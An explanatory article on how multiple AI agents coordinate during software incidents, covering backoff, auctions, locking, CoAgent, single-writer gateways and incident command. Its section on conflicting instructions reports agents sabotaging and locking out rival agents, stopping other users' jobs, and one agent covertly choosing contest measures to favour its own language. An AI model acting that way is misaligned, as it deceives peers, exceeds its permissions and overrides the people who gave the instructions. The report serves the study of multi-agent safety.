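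Delays can be partly random. In Scalable Reliable Multicast, computers closer to the source of the missing data tend to wait less, and random differences separate those at the same distance. The whiteboard program also used a base delay of 100 milliseconds for the original source of a drawing and 200 for everyone else, so the source usually supplied a missing part if it was still connected. This combines random waiting with the ranked backup ladder. For payment faults, the shop could let B draw from a range of shorter delays than A and C.

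Computers can also adjust the range themselves. In the 1995 version of the method, described in *A Reliable Multicast Framework for Light-weight Sessions*, they wait longer when duplicate requests have been common, and less when duplicates are rare but requests are slow. Simulations with fixed delays usually produced just one request when every point in the network belonged to the group, but duplicates were more common when only a small share of points did.

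An agent that receives an announcement should keep tracking the incident, because the responder may crash. On the whiteboard, a computer that receives another's request sets a new, longer timer and sends its own request if the missing part still hasn't arrived when it expires. Duplicates do little harm there because most drawing operations are idempotent, but in the shop a duplicate could take down all payments.

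The shop's agents can reduce that danger by announcing and then waiting two lags before they act. If A and B announce at nearly the same time, each will hear the other before starting, and a fixed rule such as "the lowest number wins" decides which one responds. A collision then delays the response by a few seconds instead of causing an outage. A lost announcement can still lead to two responses, as the two generals problem implies.

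### Backing off after a failed attempt

Agents also need to vary their timing when they retry. Suppose A and B send requests to a busy system at the same moment and both fail. If each waits exactly 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and 16, they will collide every time. With *exponential backoff* and *jitter*, each agent instead picks a random delay from a range that doubles after each failure. If requests less than a second apart collide, the chance of another collision is 75% with a two-second range, 44% with four seconds, 23% with eight and 12% with sixteen. The chance that all four retries collide is less than 1%.

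Anthropic's job-queue experiment, in which a shared system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests, shows what can happen when programs don't wait longer after each refusal. A program that asks for a place 30 times a second sends 108,000 requests an hour. If it waited 1 second after the first refusal and doubled the wait each time, up to 60 seconds, it would send about 65. Adding jitter, a random variation in the waits, would change that number somewhat but would stop the programs from retrying together.

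An agent that backs off may lose its place to one that keeps asking 30 times a second, so agents may not choose to back off on their own. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on such practices, but adds that the forum's success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and how readily the model collaborates. Having the system limit how often each agent can ask would be more reliable.

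When agents use backoff in an incident, the delay needs an upper limit. A one-second delay grows to 17 minutes after ten doublings, and the payment service may be ready to accept a repair for most of that time.

### Auctions

Random waiting picks a responder quickly but ignores which agent is best placed to help. An auction takes this into account. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes one in which a computer with a task to give away manages that task, and other computers bid to become its contractor. Any computer can manage one task and be a contractor for another. Smith developed the method partly through simulations of a sensor network that tracked vehicles. In that network, managers selected sensors spread across their area and sensors favored the nearest manager, so each match depended on both sides' criteria.

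If A were the manager for the payment fault, the auction would go like this:

1. A announces incident 1041, describes the fault, and says which permissions a bidder needs, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes, for example after ten seconds.
2. Each eligible agent bids. A can bid too.
3. A compares the bids and awards the incident to one agent.
4. The winner confirms, starts the repair, and reports the result to A.

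Suppose each bid states how soon the agent is free, how long its repair would take and how likely the repair is to fail. A adds the two times and, because a failed repair costs about five minutes, also adds 300 seconds multiplied by the chance of failure. The lowest score wins:

| Agent | Free in | Repair takes | Chance of failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 seconds | 120 seconds | 30% | 210 |
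| B | 60 seconds | 40 seconds | 5% | 115 |
| C | 0 seconds | 90 seconds | 10% | 120 |

B wins, although it is busy for another minute. Under Smith's rules, C would win instead, because only idle computers can bid. This restriction makes it harder for one computer to take on more than it can handle. However, an idle computer can still bid in several auctions at once and win more than one. The extra tasks then wait in a queue, where an urgent task could end up behind a trivial one. Smith was still exploring ways to move urgent tasks ahead in the queue.

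An inaccurate bid can send the incident to the wrong agent. If C put its chance of failure at 1%, its score would drop to 93 and it would beat B. C might do this because it is overconfident, even if it isn't lying. The manager can guard against this by using each agent's past results instead of the agent's own estimate.

Agents with different owners may have reasons to lie. An agent that would have to pay for the computing time might exaggerate how long it needs so that another agent gets the job. Paying the winner can solve this. In a second-price auction, each agent names the payment it wants, and the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. If A, B and C bid their repair costs of $12, $5 and $8, B wins and receives $8. Asking for more than $5 couldn't raise B's payment but could lose it the job, so honest bidding is the best strategy, provided the agents don't collude. The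 payment also removes the incentive to leave the work to others, which causes the volunteer's dilemma.

Lost messages are harder to deal with. If A's award never reaches B, A treats the incident as assigned, B treats its bid as rejected, and neither repairs the payment service. Smith assumes that a lower-level system delivers messages reliably, so ordinary awards need no confirmation. If A requires confirmation and gives the incident to C when none arrives, a lost confirmation leaves both B and C working on it. A should repeat the award to B several times before turning to C, and make sure that the payment service rejects B's commands once C has taken over.

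If the auctioneer, A, crashes after announcing the incident but before awarding it, B and C wait for a decision that never comes. They need a deadline after which one of them starts a new auction. Smith points out that no single computer's failure can block all negotiation, and that an auctioneer can detect when a winning bidder has failed and announce the task again. But the method doesn't specify who takes over a task whose auctioneer has failed.

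When nobody bids, Smith lets the manager ask agents that are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks to reply immediately. If all are busy, the manager can wait and try again. If all are ineligible, it has to relax the requirements or, in the shop's case, call a person. When most agents are busy, announcing more tasks mainly adds traffic, so idle agents announce that they are free instead.

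The Contract Net was designed for a task that starts at one computer, but all three of the shop's agents see the payment errors. If each opens its own auction, A might give the incident to B while B gives it to C. The agents can use random waiting to choose an auctioneer. They still have to choose one agent, but a duplicate auction does less harm than a duplicate repair if they notice the duplication before assigning the incident.

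### Robots that grow impatient

An agent that wins a task may still fail to complete it. Parker, in *ALLIANCE* (1998), criticises negotiation methods for paying little attention to what happens after a robot receives its task. In her alternative, each robot regularly broadcasts what it is doing and checks with its own sensors whether the work is getting done, without any negotiation.

Every robot keeps a number for each task, called its motivation, and starts the task when that number passes a threshold. In simplified notation, the motivation changes at each step as follows:

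$$m(t)=\left[m(t-1)+r(t)\right]\times F(t)\times S(t)\times N(t)\times Q(t)$$

Here *r* is the robot's impatience. It is high when nobody is working on the task and low when a teammate has recently announced that it is. A teammate's announcements keep it low only for a limited time, after which the high rate returns. The other four factors are normally 1, and any of them can become 0 and reset the motivation:

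- *F* is 0 when the robot's sensors show that the task doesn't need doing.
- *S* is 0 while the robot is busy with another task.
- *N* is 0 when the robot first hears that a particular teammate has started the task. Later messages from that teammate don't reset the motivation, so a robot that keeps failing can't hold the others off indefinitely.
- *Q* is 0 when the robot gives the task up, which Parker calls acquiescence. It does so after a set time if another robot has taken over, and after a longer time even if none has.

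Suppose the shop's agents use this rule with a threshold of 60. B's motivation to fix payment faults rises by 6 a second, so B starts after 10 seconds and announces it. C's motivation drops to 0 and then rises by 0.5 a second. If B fixes the fault within the next two minutes, C never starts. If B keeps announcing but hasn't fixed the fault, C's motivation reaches 60 at 130 seconds after the fault began, and C takes over. B hears that C has taken over and gives up.

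If B crashes instead, C notices sooner. Suppose B's last message arrives at 20 seconds and C treats 15 seconds of silence as a failure. By 35 seconds, C's motivation has reached 12.5. It then rises at the fast rate of 2 a second, and C takes over at about 59 seconds. On the backup ladder, an agent that announced a response and then got stuck could keep the others out forever. Impatience prevents this because C also watches whether payments are recovering. An ordinary program again has to supply the timing.

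In *Adaptive Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams*, Parker tested the method on two real wheeled robots that pushed a long box across a room, one at each end. Their radios allowed only one message every three seconds. When the experimenter switched one robot off, the other paused for 5 to 8 seconds, then began moving back and forth to push both ends in turn. After the missing robot returned, each pushed only one end again. When a slower, six-legged robot replaced one of the pair, the remaining wheeled robot pushed less often, which kept the box fairly straight.

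In another test, three robots had to find two mock waste spills, move them, and report progress. The experimenters blocked the robot searching for the spills. Another robot's impatience level rose until it took over, and the first robot stopped searching. The second robot used a different search method because its side sensors were broken. When the experimenters removed a robot that was moving a spill, the robot that had been reporting progress took its place. The two remaining robots then had to interrupt their work to report. Parker ran more than 50 logged trials of waste clean-up and over 30 of box pushing. These trials show that the method can work, but the papers don't give the failure rates needed for a comparison with auctions.

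Parker also proves that the team will finish its mission unless a robot fails. In that case, the only unfinished tasks are ones that the failed robot could do or that depend on its abilities. The proof assumes that robots make progress whenever they work and that their actions never create more work. Parker excludes tasks in which one robot undoes what another has done. The shop's repairs violate this condition, because C could start moving the traffic while B was still restarting the service. Before starting, C would have to wait for B to stop or have the payment service block B's commands.

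An extension of the method, L-ALLIANCE, adjusts each robot's patience by timing its teammates. A robot estimates how long a teammate will need for a task as the teammate's average time over recent attempts plus one standard deviation. The same figures could replace an overconfident agent's own estimate in an auction. Parker suggests that combining negotiation with impatience might bring the benefits of both. An auction would pick the best agent at the start, and if that agent failed, another would grow impatient and take over.

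An announcement can also include what its sender will do next. In the protocol that Chopra and colleagues propose, agents share their decisions and how those decisions would change under other conditions. They tested it on a simulated supply chain in which customer demand suddenly doubled. Agents that sent only their orders and reasons kept ordering too much or too little for more than ten rounds. When agents also sent the extra information, their orders settled in three or four rounds, and total costs fell from $7,300 to $4,251. The agents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, with three to five trials per setting, so the gain may be smaller for current models. For the payment fault, B could announce that it is restarting the service and will stop if payments haven't recovered after 60 seconds. C would then know when to prepare, as long as B does what it announced.

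### Aircraft that choose opposite directions

Airliners have used announcements with a fixed tie-breaking rule for decades. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with their transponders. If two aircraft are on course to pass dangerously close, it warns both crews, then tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

The equipment on one aircraft usually detects the threat slightly earlier. It chooses a direction from the positions and movements of the two aircraft and sends that choice to the other, which then chooses the opposite. If both choose at the same moment, they may pick the same direction. Every transponder has a unique address, so the aircraft with the higher address then reverses its choice. The equipment repeats its messages, and the crews start to manoeuvre without waiting for every acknowledgement to be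 acknowledged in turn, because waiting for certainty would be more dangerous than acting on a choice that is very probably compatible.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying towards each other's paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two stations and noticed the danger late:

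| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 seconds | The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeated the instruction to descend |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing crew radioed that they were descending on TCAS advice |
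| 8 seconds | TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

The Boeing crew followed TCAS, the Tupolev crew followed the controller, and both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. TCAS had chosen compatible directions, and the controller's instruction would also have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised because TCAS didn't send its advice to the ground and he missed the Boeing crew's message.

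German investigators found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev crew had kept descending against the advice from TCAS. They also found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The risk of conflicting instructions was already known, because two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided seventeen months earlier when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb.

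International rules now state clearly that pilots must follow TCAS when its instructions conflict with a controller's. Later versions of TCAS are also better at detecting that one aircraft isn't following its instructions, and can then reverse them.

AI agents could face the same conflict if an engineer intervenes while they are carrying out an agreed plan. Suppose B has won the auction and is restarting the payment service when an engineer, unaware of this, tells C to move the traffic. The shop would go down even though the auction had picked a single responder. The agents need a rule, set before any incident, for whether the auction or the engineer takes precedence. The engineer also needs to see the agents' announcements before giving an order.

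## Keeping responders from interfering with one another

Even when every incident has exactly one responder, responders to different incidents often work on the same systems, as do agents with routine jobs such as installing updates. Suppose B is correcting a wrong setting in the payment service while A copies that service's settings to the shop's new Canadian branch. If A reads the setting just before B corrects it, the Canadian branch opens with the wrong setting. No claim, auction or table of roles would have prevented this, because A had no part in B's incident.

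### A repair that missed a copy

*CoAgent* reports a measured case of this. The researchers ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that share software for starting, stopping and updating programs. A faulty rollout had put the wrong version of the code on three services, including one called "geo". One agent, the repairer, had to find every affected service and restore the right version. The other, the release agent, had to prepare a *canary*, a test copy of geo that would later take a small share of live traffic. It was told to look up which version geo was running and give the canary the same one.

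| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start | The repairer lists all services and finds three with the bad version |
| 4.5 seconds | The release agent reads geo's version, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 seconds | The release agent creates the canary with the bad version |
| 8.2 seconds | The repairer restores the right version on the three services |

Both agents reported success. The repairer's closing check listed the new canary, but the repairer judged it outside the incident. The canary wasn't running yet, so it set off no alarm, and the bad version would have reached customers again at the next release.

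The canary would have ended up with the right version if the agents had run one after the other, in either order. The release agent would have copied the corrected version if it had gone second, and the repairer would have found four faulty services, including the canary, if it had.

Dividing up what each agent may change is a common precaution, but it didn't prevent the problem between these two agents. The repairer changed only existing services and the release agent only created a new one, yet each relied on something the other was about to change. Dividing up what the agents may read wouldn't work either, since the repairer's job was to look everywhere.

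Coding agents have the same problem. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents removing an outdated option from Django, a toolkit for building websites. One agent deleted the option, then three others worked in parallel on the code that used it. The plan gave each of the three a separate part, but one relied on a stored value that had disappeared with the option, and two changed the same test file. Working in parallel saved about 40% of the time but broke the code. The researchers then returned the failed plan to the planning agent, which found the missed connections. Its new plan produced correct code 1.23 times as fast as doing the tasks one at a time. This method depends on a failed first attempt, which is acceptable for code that nobody is using yet but not for a running payment service.

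Each coding agent can also work on its own copy of the project and merge its changes at the end. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a team with separate copies succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a single agent and 55.5% for a team that shared one copy.

Merging catches only some conflicts, though. Mraz and colleagues describe a case in which one agent deletes a definition because it finds no code that uses it, while another sees the definition and adds code that uses it. The two edits are in different files and merge without a reported conflict, but the program no longer works. Agents also can't each work on a separate copy of a live payment service and its customers, then merge the copies afterwards.

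### Matching some one-after-another order

Database designers have a standard for deciding whether overlapping tasks have interfered. A run is *serializable* if its result matches what the same tasks would have produced one after another, in some order. The rollout case fails this test because running the tasks one at a time, in either order, would have left the canary with the right version. The shop's original outage fails it too, because restarting the payment service and moving the traffic one after the other, in either order, would have done no lasting harm.

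*Two-phase locking* achieves serializability by making agents wait. An agent locks each item before using it. Several agents can hold read locks on the same item, but a write lock blocks all other agents. The CoAgent paper tests a version in which each agent keeps all its locks until it finishes its task.

*Optimistic concurrency control* lets the agents work without locks. Each agent makes its changes in a private draft. When it finishes, the system checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If not, the agent's changes take effect all at once. Otherwise, the agent starts again.

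Both methods work well for database tasks that take a few milliseconds. Yang and colleagues point out, however, that a language model reasons for seconds or minutes between actions. Suppose other agents change each item once every ten minutes on average, at random moments. If an agent reads *k* items and works for *t* minutes, the chance that at least one of those items changes in the meantime is

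$$1-e^{-kt/10}$$

If each item changes at random about once every ten minutes, a database task that reads one item and takes 10 milliseconds has about a one in 60,000 chance that the item changes before it finishes. For an agent that works for three minutes, the chance that something it read changes is 26% with one item and 78% with five. Under optimistic control, which restarts the work when this happens, an agent that reads $k$ items and works for $t$ minutes needs $e^{kt/10}$ attempts on average. For the three-minute agent, that is 1.3 attempts with one item, 4.5 with five and 20 with ten. Agents often read far more than ten items, because they search whole projects and list every service before they decide what matters.

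With locks, agents start over less often, but they have to wait while another agent holds a lock. Cursor's locked file, a mild example, slowed twenty agents to the pace of two or three. Agents can also end up waiting for each other, which is called a *deadlock*. When the researchers repeated the rollout case with locks, both agents began by reading widely and so held many read locks. The repairer then couldn't change geo because the release agent had read it, and the release agent couldn't add a canary to the list of services because the repairer had read the list. The system broke the deadlock by cancelling the release agent's work and restarting it after the repairer had finished.

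Optimistic control is hard to use on live systems because it relies on private drafts. An agent can't restart a service in a draft, and it usually has to see how the service responds before choosing the next step. Breaking a deadlock on a live system is also awkward, because the cancelled agent's changes have already taken effect and something has to reverse them.

### Notifying agents instead of stopping them

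CoAgent's designers rely on an ability that ordinary database programs lack. A language model can judge whether someone else's change matters to its plan, and if so, it can redo only the steps that depended on the old information. Their method works like this:

1. Before the agents start, the software puts them in a fixed order, for example the repairer first and the release agent second. They still work at the same time, but the result has to match that order.
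2. Agents act only through registered tools. Each tool comes with a list of what it reads and changes.
3. When an agent reads something, the software shows it the changes made so far by agents ahead of it in the order, but hides changes by agents behind it. The software does this with saved copies where it can, and otherwise by temporarily undoing the hidden changes.
4. Changes take effect immediately. Before making one, the tool saves whatever it would need to undo it. For the deletion of a database, that means a full copy.
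5. If an agent changes something that an agent behind it has already read, the software notifies the agent behind and includes the new value. That agent decides whether its plan is affected and corrects the steps that are.
6. If two agents change the same thing in the wrong order, the software undoes the changes and applies them again in the right order, without asking a model.
7. An action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, waits until every agent ahead has finished.

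In the rollout case, the release agent got a notification as soon as the repairer corrected geo. It reread geo's version, concluded that only the canary's version was wrong, and changed it with one command. This took 6.4 seconds, whereas under optimistic control the agent spent about 29 seconds cancelling and redoing its work.

The fixed order prevents the agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose A has to set *x* to half of *y*, B has to set *y* to half of *x*, and both numbers start at 8. If each agent responded to every change by the other, A would set *x* to 4, B would set *y* to 2, A would lower *x* to 1, and they would never stop. If A comes first in the order, it sets *x* to 4 and is not notified of B's changes. B is notified that *x* is now 4, sets *y* to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if B had started after A finished.

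The researchers tested ten pairs of tasks, five from simulated office work and five from repairs to a live cluster, and ran each pair ten times. This table compares the methods. Speed and model cost are relative to running the two agents one after another, and model cost counts the text that the models read and wrote.

| Method | Speed | Model cost | What went wrong | Time in the rollout case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
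| One after another | 1 | 1 | – | 50.2 seconds |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | 87% of runs ended in a wrong state | 31.8 seconds, with the bad version left on the canary |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | well above 1 | 0.81 deadlocks per run | 53.1 seconds |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 forced restarts per run | 63.7 seconds |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | 5% of runs ended in a wrong state | 32.8 seconds |

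Because the researchers designed every test to make two agents conflict, the 13% success rate without coordination doesn't measure how often agents interfere with one another in ordinary work. Each test also involved only two agents, so the results don't show how well the method would work in a large team, where one change could set off many notifications.

The classical methods may not always be so expensive. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found that locking raised costs to at most 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A form of optimistic control added about 8% to costs on one kind of task and nothing measurable on the others. One likely reason for the difference is that Khan's agents read, generated and wrote in short rounds, so a restart threw away little work. Optimistic control may be good enough for agents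 with short tasks.

CoAgent's guarantee also depends on the agents judging conflicts correctly. In five of the 100 runs, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. The researchers used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and expect stronger models to make fewer of these mistakes, which can be hard to notice. If the release agent had dismissed its notification, the bad version would have stayed on the canary without setting off an alarm, as it did when the agents weren't coordinated.

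The guarantee also requires registered tools, which most systems don't come with. The researchers had a separate agent write tools as other agents needed them. Over 71 cluster tasks, it produced 25 tools, and all 12 that made changes had a working undo. Agents with these tools completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents that could type any command. Only one agent worked at a time in that comparison, so the improvement didn't come from preventing interference. According to the researchers, the list of tools worked as a checklist of likely faults.

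For incidents, the main weakness is that the guarantee covers only the state of the system after all the agents have finished. If B restarted the shop's payment service while C moved the traffic, CoAgent could correct the system's state afterwards, but the shop would already have lost payments. The operator could avoid this by registering both repairs as irreversible, so that C would have to wait for B, but this would bring back waiting for the most dangerous actions.

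Mraz and colleagues doubt that full serializability suits agents, because agents' tasks run for a long time and often contain other tasks. They propose separate rules for each type of resource for when other agents can see a change to it.

### Many investigators, one at the controls

A simpler safeguard is to let many agents investigate but only one make changes. Human response teams already do this. Google's *Managing Incidents* says only the operations team should modify the system during an incident. USENIX's *Managing Incidents* (2015) illustrates the danger with Malcolm, a well-meaning engineer who changes the system without coordinating with his colleagues, which the article calls freelancing.

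In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe a similar division among Google's AI agents. When an alert arrives, a group of read-only agents has about two minutes to search logs, recent changes and past incidents in parallel. Any change must go through a single gateway, which first simulates it and checks for conflicting actions already under way. Engineers can also pause all the agents' actions at once.

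Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, combined a single writer with an undo plan. In their system for repairing cloud services, the agents that detect and diagnose faults can only read, and only one agent at a time can make changes. A repair proceeds as follows:

1. The system scores how bad the situation is, based on the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
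2. The repair agent runs at most 20 commands, and the system records how to reverse each change.
3. The system calculates the score again. If the situation is no worse than before, the changes stay.
4. If it is worse, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest, and the repair agent can try something else.

In one of the paper's examples, the score rises from 15 to 22 while the agent replaces a faulty version, then falls to 11, so the repair stays. In another, the replacement is also faulty and the score reaches 30, so the undo agent brings the score back to 15.

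With GPT-4o, the system solved 9 of 13 test problems. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo failed repairs, and 2 when it had only a single attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample and GPT-4o is an old model, but the difference makes sense because, without undo, each failed repair left the service in a worse state for the next attempt. The full system took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for a single attempt. Customers would also have noticed some of the failed repairs before the undo agent reversed them.

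Having a single writer doesn't by itself prevent the fault in the rollout case. If the release agent had read geo's version, waited for its turn and then created the canary, it would still have used the bad version. The same mistake occurred in the AWS outage, where a program relied on a check it had made too early. When its turn comes, an agent should therefore reread whatever its plan depends on. Having a single writer may also make urgent repairs wait behind slow ones. Operators could instead allow one writer for each system, but then agents working on different systems could again rely on outdated information about each other's systems.

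### Limiting how much can change at once

Operators can also limit how fast agents make changes. Suppose an agent mistakenly restarts healthy servers, and an engineer needs five minutes to notice. With a limit of two restarts a minute, the agent can restart only 10 of the shop's 100 servers in that time. If each of three agents had its own limit and all three made the same mistake, they would restart 30. The limit should therefore apply to the servers as a group, whoever sends the command. Google's gateway enforces limits this way for both agents and people.

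A limit reduces the damage from a mistake but doesn't prevent the mistake, and two commands were enough to take down the shop's payments. A limit also slows necessary repairs. If all 100 servers really needed a restart, restarting two a minute would take 50 minutes.

More elaborate limits take the situation into account. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair Microsoft's cloud network. Before a repair, the system works out which services and customers would suffer if the repair went wrong, whether enough spare capacity would remain, and whether other work in progress could add to the harm. If the risk is too high, the system blocks the repair and alerts a person. The agent making the repair must also lock a device before changing it.

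Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents on their own. Fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents or compare the system with one that lacks these limits, so it is hard to tell how much the limits contribute to these results. Incidents that involve both the network and the computers attached to it still need coordination between separate groups of agents, which Malik describes as unfinished.

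### What undoing and repeating can't fix

Undoing one agent's change can damage another's work. If A returns the payment service to last week's version, it also removes a security fix that C installed yesterday. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI speeds up the writing of code, and recommend switching off the faulty feature or quickly writing a new fix instead. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, note that returning to an earlier version is usually safe, but not while the service is receiving new settings. Google's tools carry labels such as "safe", "reversible" or "destructive", and a separate check determines whether an action is allowed under current conditions.

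For some actions, the best an agent can do is *compensate*, which means taking a new action to offset the old one. If the shop charges a customer twice, B can refund the second payment, but it can't undo the bank's overdraft fee. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether an agent can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last kind. Chen and colleagues' system refuses actions it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

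*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memories and other records over time, found some form of undo in only 27 of 435 works. Reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, was even rarer. Mraz and colleagues write that incident response has no equivalent of programmers' version control, and that its effects are immediately visible and often irreversible.

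Idempotent actions avoid some of these difficulties because repeating them does no harm. An operator can make more actions safe to repeat by attaching an *idempotency key*, a unique label, to each request. If a payment company receives two refund requests with the same key, it pays only once. This can fail when an agent crashes and resumes from a saved state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the agent may then write a slightly different request, which the server treats as new. Mraz and colleagues suggest deriving the key from the task's identifier and saving everything the model produces, so that a restarted task reuses the original request.

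An idempotent action can also be based on outdated information. Suppose A reads that the shop has four servers and decides it needs six. Before A acts, C raises the number to eight. A's command to set the number to six is idempotent, but it removes two of the servers C had just added. Compare-and-set would prevent this, because A's command would fail if the number was no longer four.

### When the instructions conflict

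All these safeguards assume that every agent can finish its task without ruining another's. Anthropic tested what happens when that isn't possible. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model were told to convert a Python program on a shared machine, each to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each model did 120 runs of four hours each.

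All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They interfered with one another's programs and access to the machine, sometimes covertly, and became more aggressive as the runs went on. In the overnight computing test described earlier, some agents had stopped other users' jobs to free up a limited budget, but here the agents were also trying to keep their rivals from coming back.

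Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- by force, if one agent locked the others out
- by passivity, if all but one agent gave up
- by truce, if all three agreed on a solution, such as standing down
- unsettled, if the conflict was still going on after four hours

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Conflicts between agents built on Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models mostly ended within two hours.

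Despite the 98% figure, Mythos 5 agents weren't always peaceful. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then let them back in and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at cooperating, and can use force sooner. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, then apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a person to step in.

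Better technical coordination wouldn't have resolved the conflict. If the three agents had worked one after another, the program would have ended up in the last agent's language. That result is serializable by definition, but two of the three instructions would have gone unfulfilled. CoAgent explicitly excludes such cases. It assumes that every agent can succeed at its task in any order, and treats any exception as a mistake in the instructions. A claim or lease would have prevented the sabotage if the agents had respected it, but the language would then have depended on which agent claimed the program first.

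In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled which language to use by holding a contest to see which made the program perform best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and privately warned itself not to let the others notice. When Rust won, the other two agents conceded and abandoned their instructions. The agents had agreed to the contest without asking the people who gave those instructions whether performance should decide the choice.

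## Putting one agent in command

None of the agents that held a contest over the programming language had the authority to decide. An *incident commander* is the one person or agent with authority to direct everyone else's response. Fire services developed the role in the 1970s, and software companies later copied it.

### The Incident Command System

In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 buildings and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the fire agencies cooperated as well as they could, but communication and coordination problems held them back. The next year Congress funded research into a better system. The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists the problems its designers had to fix: too many people reported to one supervisor, agencies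 had incompatible radios and different words for the same things, and lines of authority were unclear.

The resulting Incident Command System had limited field tests in 1976, and fire crews used parts of it on real wildfires in 1978. It now covers every kind of emergency in the United States. Most of the rules below come from FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristics*, a lesson from the federal emergency agency:

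| Rule | Failure it prevents | Equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is in command from the first arrival | Gap | The first agent to claim the incident commands until another relieves it |
| Each responder has only one supervisor | Pile-up | B takes orders only from the commander |
| Responders come only on request, and check in | Pile-up | An agent can change the payment service only after the commander gives it a task |
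| A supervisor directs about five people | Both | With 20 repair agents, four supervising agents direct five each |
| A new commander gets a briefing, and everyone learns of the change | Both | The shared record always shows who is in command |

The last two rules each help prevent both failures. A commander who loses track of tasks may forget one and assign another twice, and an unclear handover can leave an incident with two commanders or none.

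Under Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-824-50010*, the first employee to arrive may take control of an incident without training as a commander, but only within their own role and training. Command can then pass to more senior people as they arrive. A company can choose whether its official on site will hand over to a manager who arrives later, but OSHA (1994), the US workplace safety agency, explained in a letter that the company must decide this beforehand.

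The system isn't as strict as the table suggests. FEMA calls the ratio of one to five a guideline that often doesn't fit. When several agencies share an incident, they can form a *unified command*, in which each agency keeps authority over its own people. Agents with different owners might need something similar, but it would give up the main advantage of a single commander, that one decision settles the matter.

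### When too many responders come

Dispatchers sent most of the fire crews that went to the World Trade Center after the attack on 11 September 2001, although it is a well-known case of responders sending themselves. City Limits' *Out of 9/11 Tragedy Came Change for FDNY* reports that only four units of the New York Fire Department went on their own. Dispatchers sent 61% of the city's engine companies and 43% of its ladder units, more than the commanders had asked for. Some engines also carried firefighters who had just finished their shift and jumped aboard.

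Much of the trouble began as the units arrived. The consultancy McKinsey, which studied the response for the department for five months, found that many units skipped the staging areas, where crews wait for an assignment (quoted in City Limits). Commanders tracked units with magnets on a suitcase-sized whiteboard. According to EHS Today's *One Year Later*, about 200 fire units came, roughly half the city's total, and the chiefs lost track of many of them. Since the chiefs didn't know which units they already had, they called for more, which added to the congestion. Many ambulances did come without a request, and emergency traffic clogged the narrow streets.

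Fire Engineering's *Excerpted Recommendations from the McKinsey Report* recommends that, if circumstances allow, off-duty firefighters join a response only after the department has recalled them and they have reported to the right place. But a ban on self-dispatch alone would have kept away only four fire units. Enforcing check-in would have done more, because the commander would have known who was there.

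A commander agent could get into the same spiral. Suppose it loses track of B during a restart and sends C to move the traffic, which takes the shop down. Before assigning another agent, the commander should therefore check the record of claims to see who is doing what, rather than rely on its working context.

### A commander who doesn't repair anything

Google modelled its incident management on the fire services' system. The commander assigns roles and holds any role that nobody else has, so every job has an owner from the start. In Google's example of an incident run without this system, an engineer is nominally in charge of troubleshooting but is also doing the repair. She is too busy to tell anyone what she is changing, and colleagues who could have helped have nothing to do.

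PagerDuty completely separates commanding an incident from fixing it. Its *Incident Commander* tells commanders not to make repairs, read logs or look at graphs. They don't need deep technical knowledge, and an intern can qualify. During an incident, the commander outranks everyone on the call, including the chief executive. PagerDuty's *Different Roles* adds a deputy, who watches the timers and can take over at any moment.

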